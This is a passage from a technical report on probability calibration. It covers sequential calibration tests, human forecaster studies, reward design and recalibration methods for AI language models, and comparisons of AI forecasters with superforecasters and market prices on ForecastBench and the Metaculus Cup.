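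Forecasts made well ahead fall between the two cases. With daily forecasts a week ahead, the judge can run seven opponents, one for each day of the week, and each faces full feedback. But she can't stop as soon as their average wealth reaches 20 dollars, because she could use information that arrives between a forecast and its outcome to choose when to stop. Arnold and colleagues correct for this by averaging the highest wealth each opponent has reached so far and multiplying the threshold by *e* ln *h*, where *h* is the number of opponents and *e* is about 2.718. The average must reach about 106 dollars for seven opponents, and about 135 for the twelve needed to test monthly inflation forecasts a year ahead. Arnold and colleagues found that the tests generally had less power at longer lead times.

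### Repeated forecasts of one event

Forecasters often revise their probability for the same event many times, sometimes daily for months, as with an election. A hundred such forecasts share one outcome, so they count as little more than one forecast in a test of frequencies. But the revisions also provide evidence about calibration. If today's forecast is 60 percent and the forecaster expects to give 70 percent tomorrow, today's forecast should already be 70 percent. A calibrated forecaster's successive probabilities for one event therefore form a martingale, which means that the earlier forecasts alone cannot be used to predict whether the next revision will be up or down on average.

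*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, June 2026) presents a test of whether a sequence of forecasts is calibrated. For each pair of successive forecasts, the test draws a simulated outcome using the later forecast's probability and scores the earlier forecast against it. If the forecaster says 60 percent on Monday and 65 percent on Tuesday, the test draws "yes" with probability 65 percent and scores Monday's forecast against the draw. Only the last forecast is scored against the real outcome. If the sequence is calibrated, the simulated outcomes behave like real outcomes of calibrated forecasts made with full feedback, so the standard tests apply to them. The random draws add noise, so two people who test the same forecasts can get different results.

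The test can catch a forecaster that updates too slowly. In one invented example, the forecaster always moves halfway from its last forecast to the best one available. If it starts at 50 percent and the evidence then supports 80, it moves to 65, then 72.5, and so on. After one rise, an observer can predict the next. An opponent could profit from this by buying a ticket on the event at 65 cents and selling it at 72.5, which is the kind of bet *The diachronic Bayesian* uses.

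Another of their forecasters predicts a quantity that changes by a random amount each day, and believes the standard deviation of these changes is twice its true value. The average of each forecast is correct, so checking only the averages would not reveal the error. The new test can detect that the forecast distributions are too wide, but mainly near the end. Ten days before the last forecast, the results it examines have 93 percent of the variance they should have, which is hard to distinguish from the correct amount. When the test compares the last forecast with the real outcome, the figure is 25 percent.

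Wilkinson and Ferro say that their test mainly checks whether successive forecasts are consistent with one another. Replacing the real outcome with that of an unrelated event would change only the final comparison, so a long sequence would probably still pass. They also construct a miscalibrated sequence that passes at every step, although comparing its first forecast directly with its last would reveal the fault. Their examples are all mathematical, and they leave open how to apply the test to real forecasts. A forecaster that gives the correct base rate on the first day and never revises it should pass every comparison, including the one with the outcome, because its forecasts are calibrated even though they do not distinguish events that happen from those that don't. A record of 100 daily forecasts for each of 50 elections can show in detail how a forecaster revises its probabilities,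 but it contains only 50 outcomes to check them against.

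## What outcome feedback has done for people and for AI models

Forecasters can learn from a record of their past forecasts, and others can use the record to evaluate them. To show that outcome feedback has improved calibration, a researcher has to measure calibration before and after the feedback, then check whether the improvement carries over to new questions. Most of the evidence about people and AI models lacks at least one of these measurements.

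### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of people who get quick feedback and are well calibrated. The review *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reproduces Murphy and Winkler's data on 24,859 rain forecasts made in Chicago during the four years to June 1976. The observed frequencies stay close to the forecasts along the whole scale. Murphy and Winkler attribute this partly to the forecasters' long experience of stating probabilities. But the data include no forecasts from before the feedback began, and no comparable group that went without it. The forecasters also had training in meteorology and statistical guidance from computers, and either could have improved their calibration.

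A Dutch experiment came closer to a before-and-after comparison. In October 1980, forecasters at Zierikzee began giving probabilities for wind, visibility and rain. In the first year their probabilities were too high for every kind of event, and for many events they did worse than the long-run average would have. In October 1981 the researchers showed them a detailed analysis of their individual and joint results. Murphy and Daan (1984), in *Impacts of Feedback and Experience on the Quality of Subjective Probability Forecasts*, found that in the second year the probabilities were less inflated and the scores improved substantially. Without a control group, they could not tell whether the improvement came from the analysis, a year's practice or weather that was easier to forecast.

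### Training on quiz questions

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, had more control over the feedback. Volunteers answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. The main experiment had 11 sessions of 200 questions, and volunteers received a full personal report on their calibration after each session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first report. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with only three sessions.

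The gain carried over modestly to questions of different difficulty or subject matter, and to questions with four possible answers. It did not carry over to tasks where people had to give a range for an unknown quantity or tell European handwriting from American.

This pattern suggests that the volunteers mainly learned how to use the probability scale. Someone who finds that only 75 percent of their "90 percent" answers are right can learn from that one report to say 75 instead. This lesson helps less when the task has a different scale or the person's errors are different. The volunteers also received their feedback in batches of 200, so they could not use the answer to one question when giving a probability for the next.

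### Feedback that is slow or selective

Doctors make many more judgements than the quiz volunteers did, but often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, asked nine physicians to estimate the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough, then used chest X-rays to find out who had it. When the physicians put the probability close to 90 percent, the highest they gave, fewer than one in five of the patients had pneumonia.

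An error of this size can go unnoticed in ordinary practice. Suppose a doctor estimates an 80 percent chance of pneumonia for each of 100 patients and treats them all without an X-ray. Only 20 have it, but 95 recover because most coughs clear up anyway, so the doctor sees what look like 95 successful treatments. But the study does not prove that poor feedback caused the errors. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so the physicians may have given high probabilities out of caution.

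### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by the research agency of the US intelligence services from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers answered questions about elections, conflicts and economic events, and saw their scores as the questions were resolved. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before.

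Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that the training improved both calibration and discrimination in the first two years. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years and reports that the training, which took less than an hour, lowered Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with the control group. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training. The questions were new each year, so the training carried over to events that the course had not mentioned.

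*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of forecasts by thousands of people on hundreds of events. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and the gap was largest in the most confident forecasts. As new information arrived, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Training reduced the overconfidence.

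The random assignment shows that instruction works, but it does not isolate the effect of outcome feedback, because both trained and untrained forecasters learned the outcomes. The effect of practice is harder to interpret because the people who made the most forecasts chose to do so and may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Why rewarding correct answers does not calibrate an AI model

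Developers can give an AI model far more feedback than any of these people received, but the effect of that feedback depends on what the developers reward. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces several responses to a question, a formula gives each a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

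Suppose the model also states its confidence. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the stated confidence is 55 percent or 100 percent. Training therefore does nothing to control the stated confidence, which can drift to any value. The reward also favors guessing, since a guess sometimes earns 1 and answering "I don't know" never does.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If the model gives an answer with confidence *q*, the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and −*q*² when it is wrong. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

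*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²].

The bracketed term is the expected Brier score, which is lowest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*(1 − *p*), so the highest expected reward for that answer is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, with a confidence equal to its chance of being right.

The reward for correctness is still necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right would have an expected reward of −0.24 at best, while a nonsense answer with zero confidence would earn 0, the highest possible reward. Under the combined reward, the 60 percent answer earns up to 0.36 on average and the nonsense answer still earns 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score would make the nonsense answer the better choice again, because the expected reward for the 60 percent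 answer would be at best 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. Damani and colleagues show that the combination works for any proper score with a suitable bound, which the logarithmic score lacks. This problem doesn't arise when a model forecasts a yes-or-no event that someone else has chosen, because the model can't pick an event that is certain not to happen.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For many of the questions, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs. The table gives the binned calibration error in percentage points. The last column gives the average error across six other sets of questions, on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

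| Training | Correct answers, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Calibration error, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 | 46 |
| Reward for correctness with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 21 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowered the calibration error on the practised questions from 53 points to 37, but only because more answers were right. The model got 37 percent of these questions wrong, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, exactly what they would be for a model that gave 100 percent confidence every time. On the other kinds of question, it was wrong 46 percent of the time, and its calibration error was also 46 points.

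The Brier penalty almost removed the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the average error was 21 points. With an error of that size, a model that states 80 percent confidence could easily be right only 60 percent of the time. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers did worse, leaving errors of 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on unfamiliar ones.

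The reward had a much larger effect than instructions. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on the practised questions fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 9 points even when they told it to skip that analysis.

### Training on settled questions

A question with a known answer tests whether a model can judge its own knowledge. Forecasting also involves events that nobody can be sure of, and each provides only one outcome to learn from. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such outcomes in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. The paper's authors include Philip Tetlock, a leader of the Good Judgment Project, and three people who work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software built the questions.

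The researchers collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7 to 90 days between forecast and outcome. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and then gave a probability. Training took place after the events, but the model saw only what a forecaster could have read in advance. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing.

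The model made eight forecasts for each training question. The training method compares each forecast's reward with the average for its group. Suppose that there are only two forecasts, 60 and 80 percent, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. If the event happens, the 80 percent forecast does better than the average by 0.06. If it doesn't, the 80 percent forecast does worse by 0.14. Over many similar questions where the event happens with frequency *p*, the expected advantage of saying 80 is

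0.06*p* − 0.14(1 − *p*) = 0.2*p* − 0.14.

This is positive only when *p* is above 70 percent, the midpoint of the two forecasts. A single outcome can therefore push the model in the wrong direction, but over many questions training favours the forecast closer to the true frequency.

A common version of the method also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. In the example, this would turn both 0.06 and 0.14 into 1. Training would then push the model towards 80 instead of 60 whenever *p* was above 50 percent, even for an event with a 65 percent chance. Turtel and colleagues left out this division because it would have distorted the scoring rule's incentives.

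They trained five copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different proper scoring rule. The two "beta" scores come from a family of rules that let the designer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. Ranking accuracy, in the last column, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't.

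| Reward | Calibration error, points | Brier score | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.0 | 0.186 | 72.5% |
| Logarithmic | 4.3 | 0.165 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 5.7 | 0.165 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 5.4 | 0.168 | 73.5% |
| Beta, weighted to low probabilities | 4.5 | 0.168 | 73.7% |
| Beta, weighted to the middle | 9.5 | 0.173 | 73.7% |

Four of the five rewards cut the calibration error by about half or more. Ranking accuracy rose by less than three percentage points, so the model, like the quiz volunteers, learned much more about how to use the probability scale than about which events would happen. The events in the test happened 28.5 percent of the time. A forecaster who gave that figure for every question would have had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.204, so all the models in the table showed some discrimination.

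The choice of reward mattered even though honest forecasts earn the best expected score under all five. The score weighted to the middle hardly distinguishes a forecast of 5 percent from one of 15, which probably explains why it did least for calibration on questions where most events did not happen. The difference should disappear with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but 7,000 outcomes are far too few for that. The ranking of the better rewards is uncertain because Turtel and colleagues trained most of the models only once. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier training with three random starts, small differences in overall performance changed.

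The test questions came from the same period and question-writing process as the training questions, so the result shows that the gain carries over to unseen questions similar to those in training, but not whether it carries over to other kinds.

Earlier work found similar gains with other models. A review, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes a model with 14 billion parameters that matched the reported accuracy of larger models and was better calibrated. It is probably the model, with a Brier score of about 0.19, that Turtel and other co-authors trained in 2025 on past questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The review treats such results as a sign, but not proof, that a good reward can partly make up for a smaller model. It also warns that settled questions may already appear in the text a model was first trained on. The model may then have memorized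 the outcomes, and rewarding it for recalling them would make it overconfident about events whose outcomes it hasn't memorized.

### Recalibrating a model's forecasts with Platt scaling

Developers can also leave the model alone and correct its probabilities afterwards. A coherent forecaster could not do this to its own forecasts, but the developers are correcting somebody else's. The usual method is *Platt scaling*, which works on the *log odds* of a probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The log odds are zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below. The corrected forecast *r* satisfies

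ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = *a* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*.

A slope *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50 percent, and a slope between 0 and 1 moves them towards it. The intercept *b* raises or lowers all the forecasts. Developers choose the two numbers that would have given the best logarithmic score on questions that have already settled. With *a* = 1.73 and *b* = 0, for example, 60 percent becomes 67 percent, 85 becomes 95, and 50 stays the same.

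As long as *a* is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so Platt scaling can improve calibration but not discrimination. Unlike replacing each forecast with an observed frequency, it requires estimating only two numbers, so a few hundred outcomes may be enough.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI bots, tested the method on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. The correction lowered their Brier score by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. A forecaster whose forecasts were all about 13 percentage points from the true frequency would gain 0.016 by correcting them.

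### Corrections in two forecasting systems

The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, applies Platt scaling as its last step (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). Several copies of a language model first research the same question independently, choosing their own searches, and each give a probability. A supervising copy reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. It replaces the average of their forecasts with its own only if it is highly confident in the change. Platt scaling then stretches the resulting forecast with a slope of √3, about 1.73.

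The developers took this slope from earlier theoretical work instead of learning it from the system's outcomes, to avoid fitting it too closely to one set of questions. They wanted to move the forecasts away from 50 percent because they found that language models give probabilities too close to it, such as 60 percent when the evidence supported 85.

Averaging can cause the same problem. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, see independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 75 percent, which is odds of 3 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence support odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent, but the average forecast is still 75 percent. Copies of one model that read much of the same news have less independent evidence than these two forecasters, so their average should be moved a smaller distance away from 50 percent.

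Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. The uncorrected Brier score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Slope fixed in advance | Learned from the same set of questions | Learned from a different set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

*Isotonic regression* adjusts the forecasts using a rising step function of any shape, so it can fit more complicated errors than Platt scaling but requires estimating more from the data. When the developers fitted the corrections on a different set of questions, Platt scaling kept about half of its gain and isotonic regression kept only about a seventh. The fixed slope did almost as well as one fitted on the same questions. But a fixed slope can improve forecasts only if its designer has guessed the direction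 of the error correctly, and that guess can be checked only against outcomes.

In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) applies a separate correction to each source of questions. His system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, keeps a running summary with a probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. A language model revises this summary after each search, for up to ten steps. The system repeats the process five times and averages the log odds of the results.

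A single correction for all sources can do harm. Some ForecastBench questions ask about events that almost never happen, and forecasts near zero are correct for them. If forecasts from other sources are overconfident, a single curve might need a slope of 0.7, which would turn a correct 1 percent into about 4 percent. Murphy therefore adds an offset δ for each source to the log odds. The formula becomes

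ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = *a* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b* + δ.

*Hierarchical* Platt scaling adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared offsets during fitting. The curve for a source with few settled questions therefore stays close to the shared curve, while the curve for a source with many can move further from it.

Murphy measures performance with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50. The hierarchical correction raised the full system's index from 73.4 to 73.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the prompt left out market prices and base rates, the correction changed the index from 69.4 to 69.3. The paper's abstract lists hierarchical calibration among the components that gave significant gains, but the figures support this only for a simpler system that answers in one step without searching.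 That system's index rose from 65.3 to 68.0 when it received the prices and base rates.

Even there, most of the gain from the correction made up for a loss caused by the base rates. On questions built from economic and other data series, the simple system scored 59.8 without the base rates and 51.9 with them, and the correction raised the score only to 56.9. The full system could search for evidence about each question and depended less on the base rates, which may be why it had so little to correct.

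### Whether the gains survive on unfamiliar questions

All these corrections apply one curve to every question, or one curve per source. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), uses the question's text as well as the forecast. It is a small language model trained to take a question and another model's forecast and produce a distribution over the possible probabilities of the event. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

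The name comes from the *beta distribution*, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The distributions with parameters (3, 2) and (30, 20) both have a mean of 60 percent, but the second is much narrower. A single yes-or-no outcome cannot distinguish them, because both give "yes" the same probability. To teach the calibrator how wide to make the distribution, Dai and colleagues also train it to match the spread of human forecasts on the platform Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket. They combine five beta distributions so that the result can have more than one peak when people disagree sharply.

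They trained it on 7,824 questions that settled before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that settled between August 2025 and January 2026, all from those two platforms. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the original forecaster, the calibration error fell from 10.4 percentage points to 2.7, and the Brier score fell from 0.146 to 0.125. Training on outcomes alone gave nearly the same calibration error, 3.6 points, and for two of the other models it did slightly better than training on both outcomes and human forecasts. The human forecasts mainly improved discrimination.

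The average human forecast had a calibration error of 5.5 points, worse than the calibrator's, but a Brier score of only 0.061. People were far better at telling which events would happen. This may be partly because the Polymarket figures include prices from close to the end of a question, when more was known.

Dai and colleagues then tested the corrections, without retraining them, on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. The test included two models that other researchers had trained on forecasting questions. Future-as-a-label-32B learned from 5,120 questions with a logarithmic reward, and OpenForecaster-8B learned from about 52,000 news-based questions with a reward that combined accuracy and the Brier score. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

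| Forecaster | Error on Metaculus and Polymarket | Error on Kalshi | Brier score on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, uncorrected | 11.1 | 9.7 | 0.238 |
| with Platt scaling | 7.9 | 14.8 | 0.251 |
| with isotonic regression | 4.0 | 14.1 | 0.244 |
| with the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 4.6 | 5.9 | 0.228 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 4.6 | 15.9 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-8B, uncorrected | 16.4 | 11.6 | 0.258 |
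| with Platt scaling | 9.4 | 14.6 | 0.258 |
| with isotonic regression | 5.4 | 15.2 | 0.258 |
| with the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 5.0 | 6.1 | 0.235 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 8.4 | 9.3 | 0.244 |

On the first two platforms, every correction and both trained models improved calibration. On Kalshi, Platt scaling and isotonic regression made it worse. Future-as-a-label-32B, a trained version of Qwen3-32B, had less than half the original model's error on the first two platforms but more than 1.5 times its error on Kalshi. Its Brier score on Kalshi was worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50 percent. OpenForecaster-8B kept some of its advantage on Kalshi.

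One likely reason is that events happened at a different rate on the new platform. If most events in the training data did not happen, the model or the correction learns to lower its probabilities, which causes errors where events happen more often. A calibrator that uses the question's text can learn to lower some kinds of forecast and leave others unchanged, which may explain why the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator did best. But the evidence for this calibrator comes from its own developers and a single outside platform.

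The direction of the error also varies between systems. Dai and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were overconfident, but the AIA team found that its averaged forecasts were too close to 50 percent. The slope of 1.73 that helps the AIA Forecaster would make an overconfident model worse. A user who adopts someone else's correction therefore needs settled forecasts from the exact system they will apply it to, on the same kind of question.

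### What the theorems assume and what the models do

Dawid's theorem concerns a forecaster that takes each outcome into account when making later forecasts. A weather forecaster does roughly this. Most of these AI models learn from one large collection of settled questions. Their developers then freeze them, so later misses do not change their forecasts.

None of the models has an explicit prior over all sequences of outcomes, but a frozen model that doesn't adjust to its track record behaves as if it had a prior that treats the questions as independent. If a forecaster with such a prior gives 90 percent to each of 100 events, it must give a probability of about 1 in 40 million to 70 or fewer of them happening. A 20-point gap between a model's probabilities and how often the events happen is common enough on unfamiliar questions that a sensible forecaster would give it a higher probability.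 A forecaster whose prior allowed for such an error would lower its later probabilities as the misses accumulated.

The models are not fully coherent either. Damani and colleagues asked their models the same question many times and added up the confidence they gave to different answers, only one of which could be right. The total often exceeded 100 percent on unfamiliar kinds of questions, even after training with the Brier penalty.

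The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster starts each question at 50 percent, and its language model decides how far each piece of evidence should move the probability. Despite its name, it does not apply Bayes's theorem to a prior over outcomes. In one run, on whether the WorldAtlas website would show the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date, the probability rose from 5 to 65 percent after the system found President Trump's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico. It then fell to 28 percent when the system found that the site uses fixed map images. The five runs on this question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In these updates the system learns from evidence within one question. It learns from outcomes on other questions only through the final correction and the base rates in its prompt.

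Murphy tests that correction by leaving out one question at a time and fitting the curve to all the others. This keeps a question's own outcome from influencing its correction, but the others include questions that settled later. All the forecasts date from 26 October or 9 November 2025, so a forecaster working at the time could not have known most of those outcomes. The test estimates how well the correction would do on similar questions once many outcomes are in, but it does not show what feedback would have achieved as the outcomes arrived.

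Foster and Hart's correction updates after every outcome and has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. A curve fitted once has no such guarantee, and it relies on forecasts for new questions having the same pattern of errors as forecasts for old ones. Developers could come closer to sequential feedback by refitting the curve whenever more questions settle. ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, so new outcomes arrive regularly. FutureWorld, a system described in the review, goes further by letting a model look for evidence on open questions and rewarding it when they settle.

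More frequent updating would make the selection of outcomes matter more. Developers already leave out questions that they can't settle clearly, and some also exclude thinly traded markets or whole subjects. Their models learn nothing about those questions, much as doctors learn little about patients who never return. Deadlines create another bias. A question such as "Will the minister resign before the end of the year?" can settle as "yes" in March but as "no" only in December. Suppose 100 such questions each have a true chance of 20 percent, and resignations are spread evenly over the year. By the end of March about five have settled, all as "yes". A developer who refits the correction then would raise every forecast, although the original 20 percent was right. To avoid this, the developer has to wait until all the questions with the same deadline have settled.

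## What the forecasting records of AI systems showed by late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had competed in public against skilled human forecasters and market prices on thousands of questions. Most of these records measure accuracy, using scores that combine calibration with discrimination. Two other studies measured calibration directly, but they tested models that did not search for information, unlike the systems at the top of the leaderboards.

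### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Each round of ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from economic statistics, share prices, conflict records and similar series. The rest are "market" questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other platforms. Forecast horizons range from a week to ten years. For human comparison, ForecastBench uses the median forecast of 39 *superforecasters* (the Good Judgment Project's name for its most accurate volunteers), who answered a single round in July 2024.

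In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The leading system, from the firm Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. This means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41 percent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute cautioned that the confidence intervals overlap and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

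The superforecasters and the AI systems mostly answered different questions. The superforecasters' record contains 57 settled market questions from one round, while AI entrants have up to 3,076 from 33 rounds. To compare them, ForecastBench subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty from the forecast's squared error. For market questions, this measure is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a negative adjusted score means a lower error than the market's. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173.

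The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of 423,396 settled market forecasts, found that the average entrant does better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market than on easy ones. But correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters answered would change their score by only 0.0006.

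Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the human baseline, though the firm sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer. It points out that developers have kept improving their systems while the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas the firm's teams normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that a comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until new results are in, the July report shows that the best systems perform close to how 39 people did in one session, and such people may be able to do much better.

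The published scores can also mislead anyone who compares them across dates. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. By 10 August the superforecasters' figure had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions back into the index, and that average had risen by 37 percent.

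ForecastBench measures accuracy, and an accuracy score puts only a loose limit on miscalibration. In Murphy's formula, discrimination cannot exceed uncertainty, so the calibration error cannot exceed the Brier score. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.083 would therefore allow a typical gap of up to 29 percentage points (the square root of 0.083) between their forecasts and the observed frequencies.

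### How copying a price produces a good record

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A price is already a forecast, because traders who think it is wrong can profit by moving it. An entrant that submits the price unchanged therefore gets the market's calibration and discrimination without knowing anything about the event. According to Good Judgment, the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched exactly.

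Dominus calculated how an entrant would score by only copying market prices. The index is 100 × (1 − √(*s* + *C*)), where *s* is the adjusted score and *C* is the average squared error of the market prices, 0.0769. Copying the price on the due date gives *s* = 0 and an index of 72.3. The price that entrants see is ten days older and less accurate, so copying it raises *s* to 0.0076 and lowers the index to 70.9.

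| Forecaster | Adjusted score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | about +0.158 | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | about +0.025 | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price shown | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

On market questions, ForecastBench's own models did little better than always forecasting 50 percent when they weren't shown the market price. Seeing the price improved their scores by about 16 points, but they would have done better by copying it. Their good scores on these questions are therefore mainly evidence of the market's accuracy. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their written explanations.

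A forecast close to the market price does not prove copying, since a system could reach the same number from its own research. Either way, for a user who can look up the price, the system is only as useful as its improvement on that price.

### Whether any entrant beats the market

Dominus compared 527 entrants, each with at least 50 settled market questions, with the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Cassi (one-sided p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came closest to doing significantly better.

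The correction matters because luck alone will make some of 527 entrants look good. Even without the correction, 437 clearly did worse than the market. The other 90 may be no better or worse than the market. If that were true of all 90 and their results were independent, the best of them would have a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30 percent of the time. Cassi's result therefore doesn't show that it can beat the market.

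Dominus argues that an uncorrected test is appropriate for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had already singled them out. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench had chosen as its comparison group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for topping the leaderboard, which uses much of the same data as the test.

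The main finding, that no entrant demonstrably beat the price it was shown, rests on a test against the price on the due date, which no entrant had seen in the prompt. Against the older price in the prompt, Cassi's average advantage would be roughly 0.030 instead of 0.022, but Dominus did not test whether the larger advantage is significant. Also, 69 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored higher than the baseline of copying the price shown.

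The finding also depends on testing each direction separately. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to 5 percent of all findings. If both directions are tested together, the 442 clear losers loosen the threshold enough that Cassi and the superforecasters both pass. But 5 percent of 444 findings is about 22, so both of these findings could be false and the method would still meet its target.

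The index figures in the table come from simple arithmetic on the published scores. The count of 442 depends on one analyst's processing of the public files, so it deserves less weight until someone else repeats the count. The data support the narrower conclusion that most entrants would have done better by submitting a fresh market price. It remains unclear whether the best entrants can improve on that price.

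Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test of forecasts for the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and according to its explanations, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better than both in September 2025, when they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100 percent and the cut happened. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, so this record is too short to show that the superforecasters were calibrated at 100 percent.

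### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, among hundreds of entrants. The questions had a four-month horizon and covered subjects such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the eventual answer and the longer they stayed close. The Cup measures accuracy relative to other entrants, and it rewards those who update early and answer many questions.

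Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that luck has a large influence on the ranking because each Cup has only about fifty questions. Suppose that 100 equally skilled forecasters enter, and that on each question the difference between a forecaster's Brier score and the group average has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 50 questions, the standard deviation of a forecaster's average difference is 0.1/√50, or about 0.014. If their luck is independent, the best of the 100 will on average beat the group's Brier score by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.035, even though its expected advantage in the next Cup is zero.

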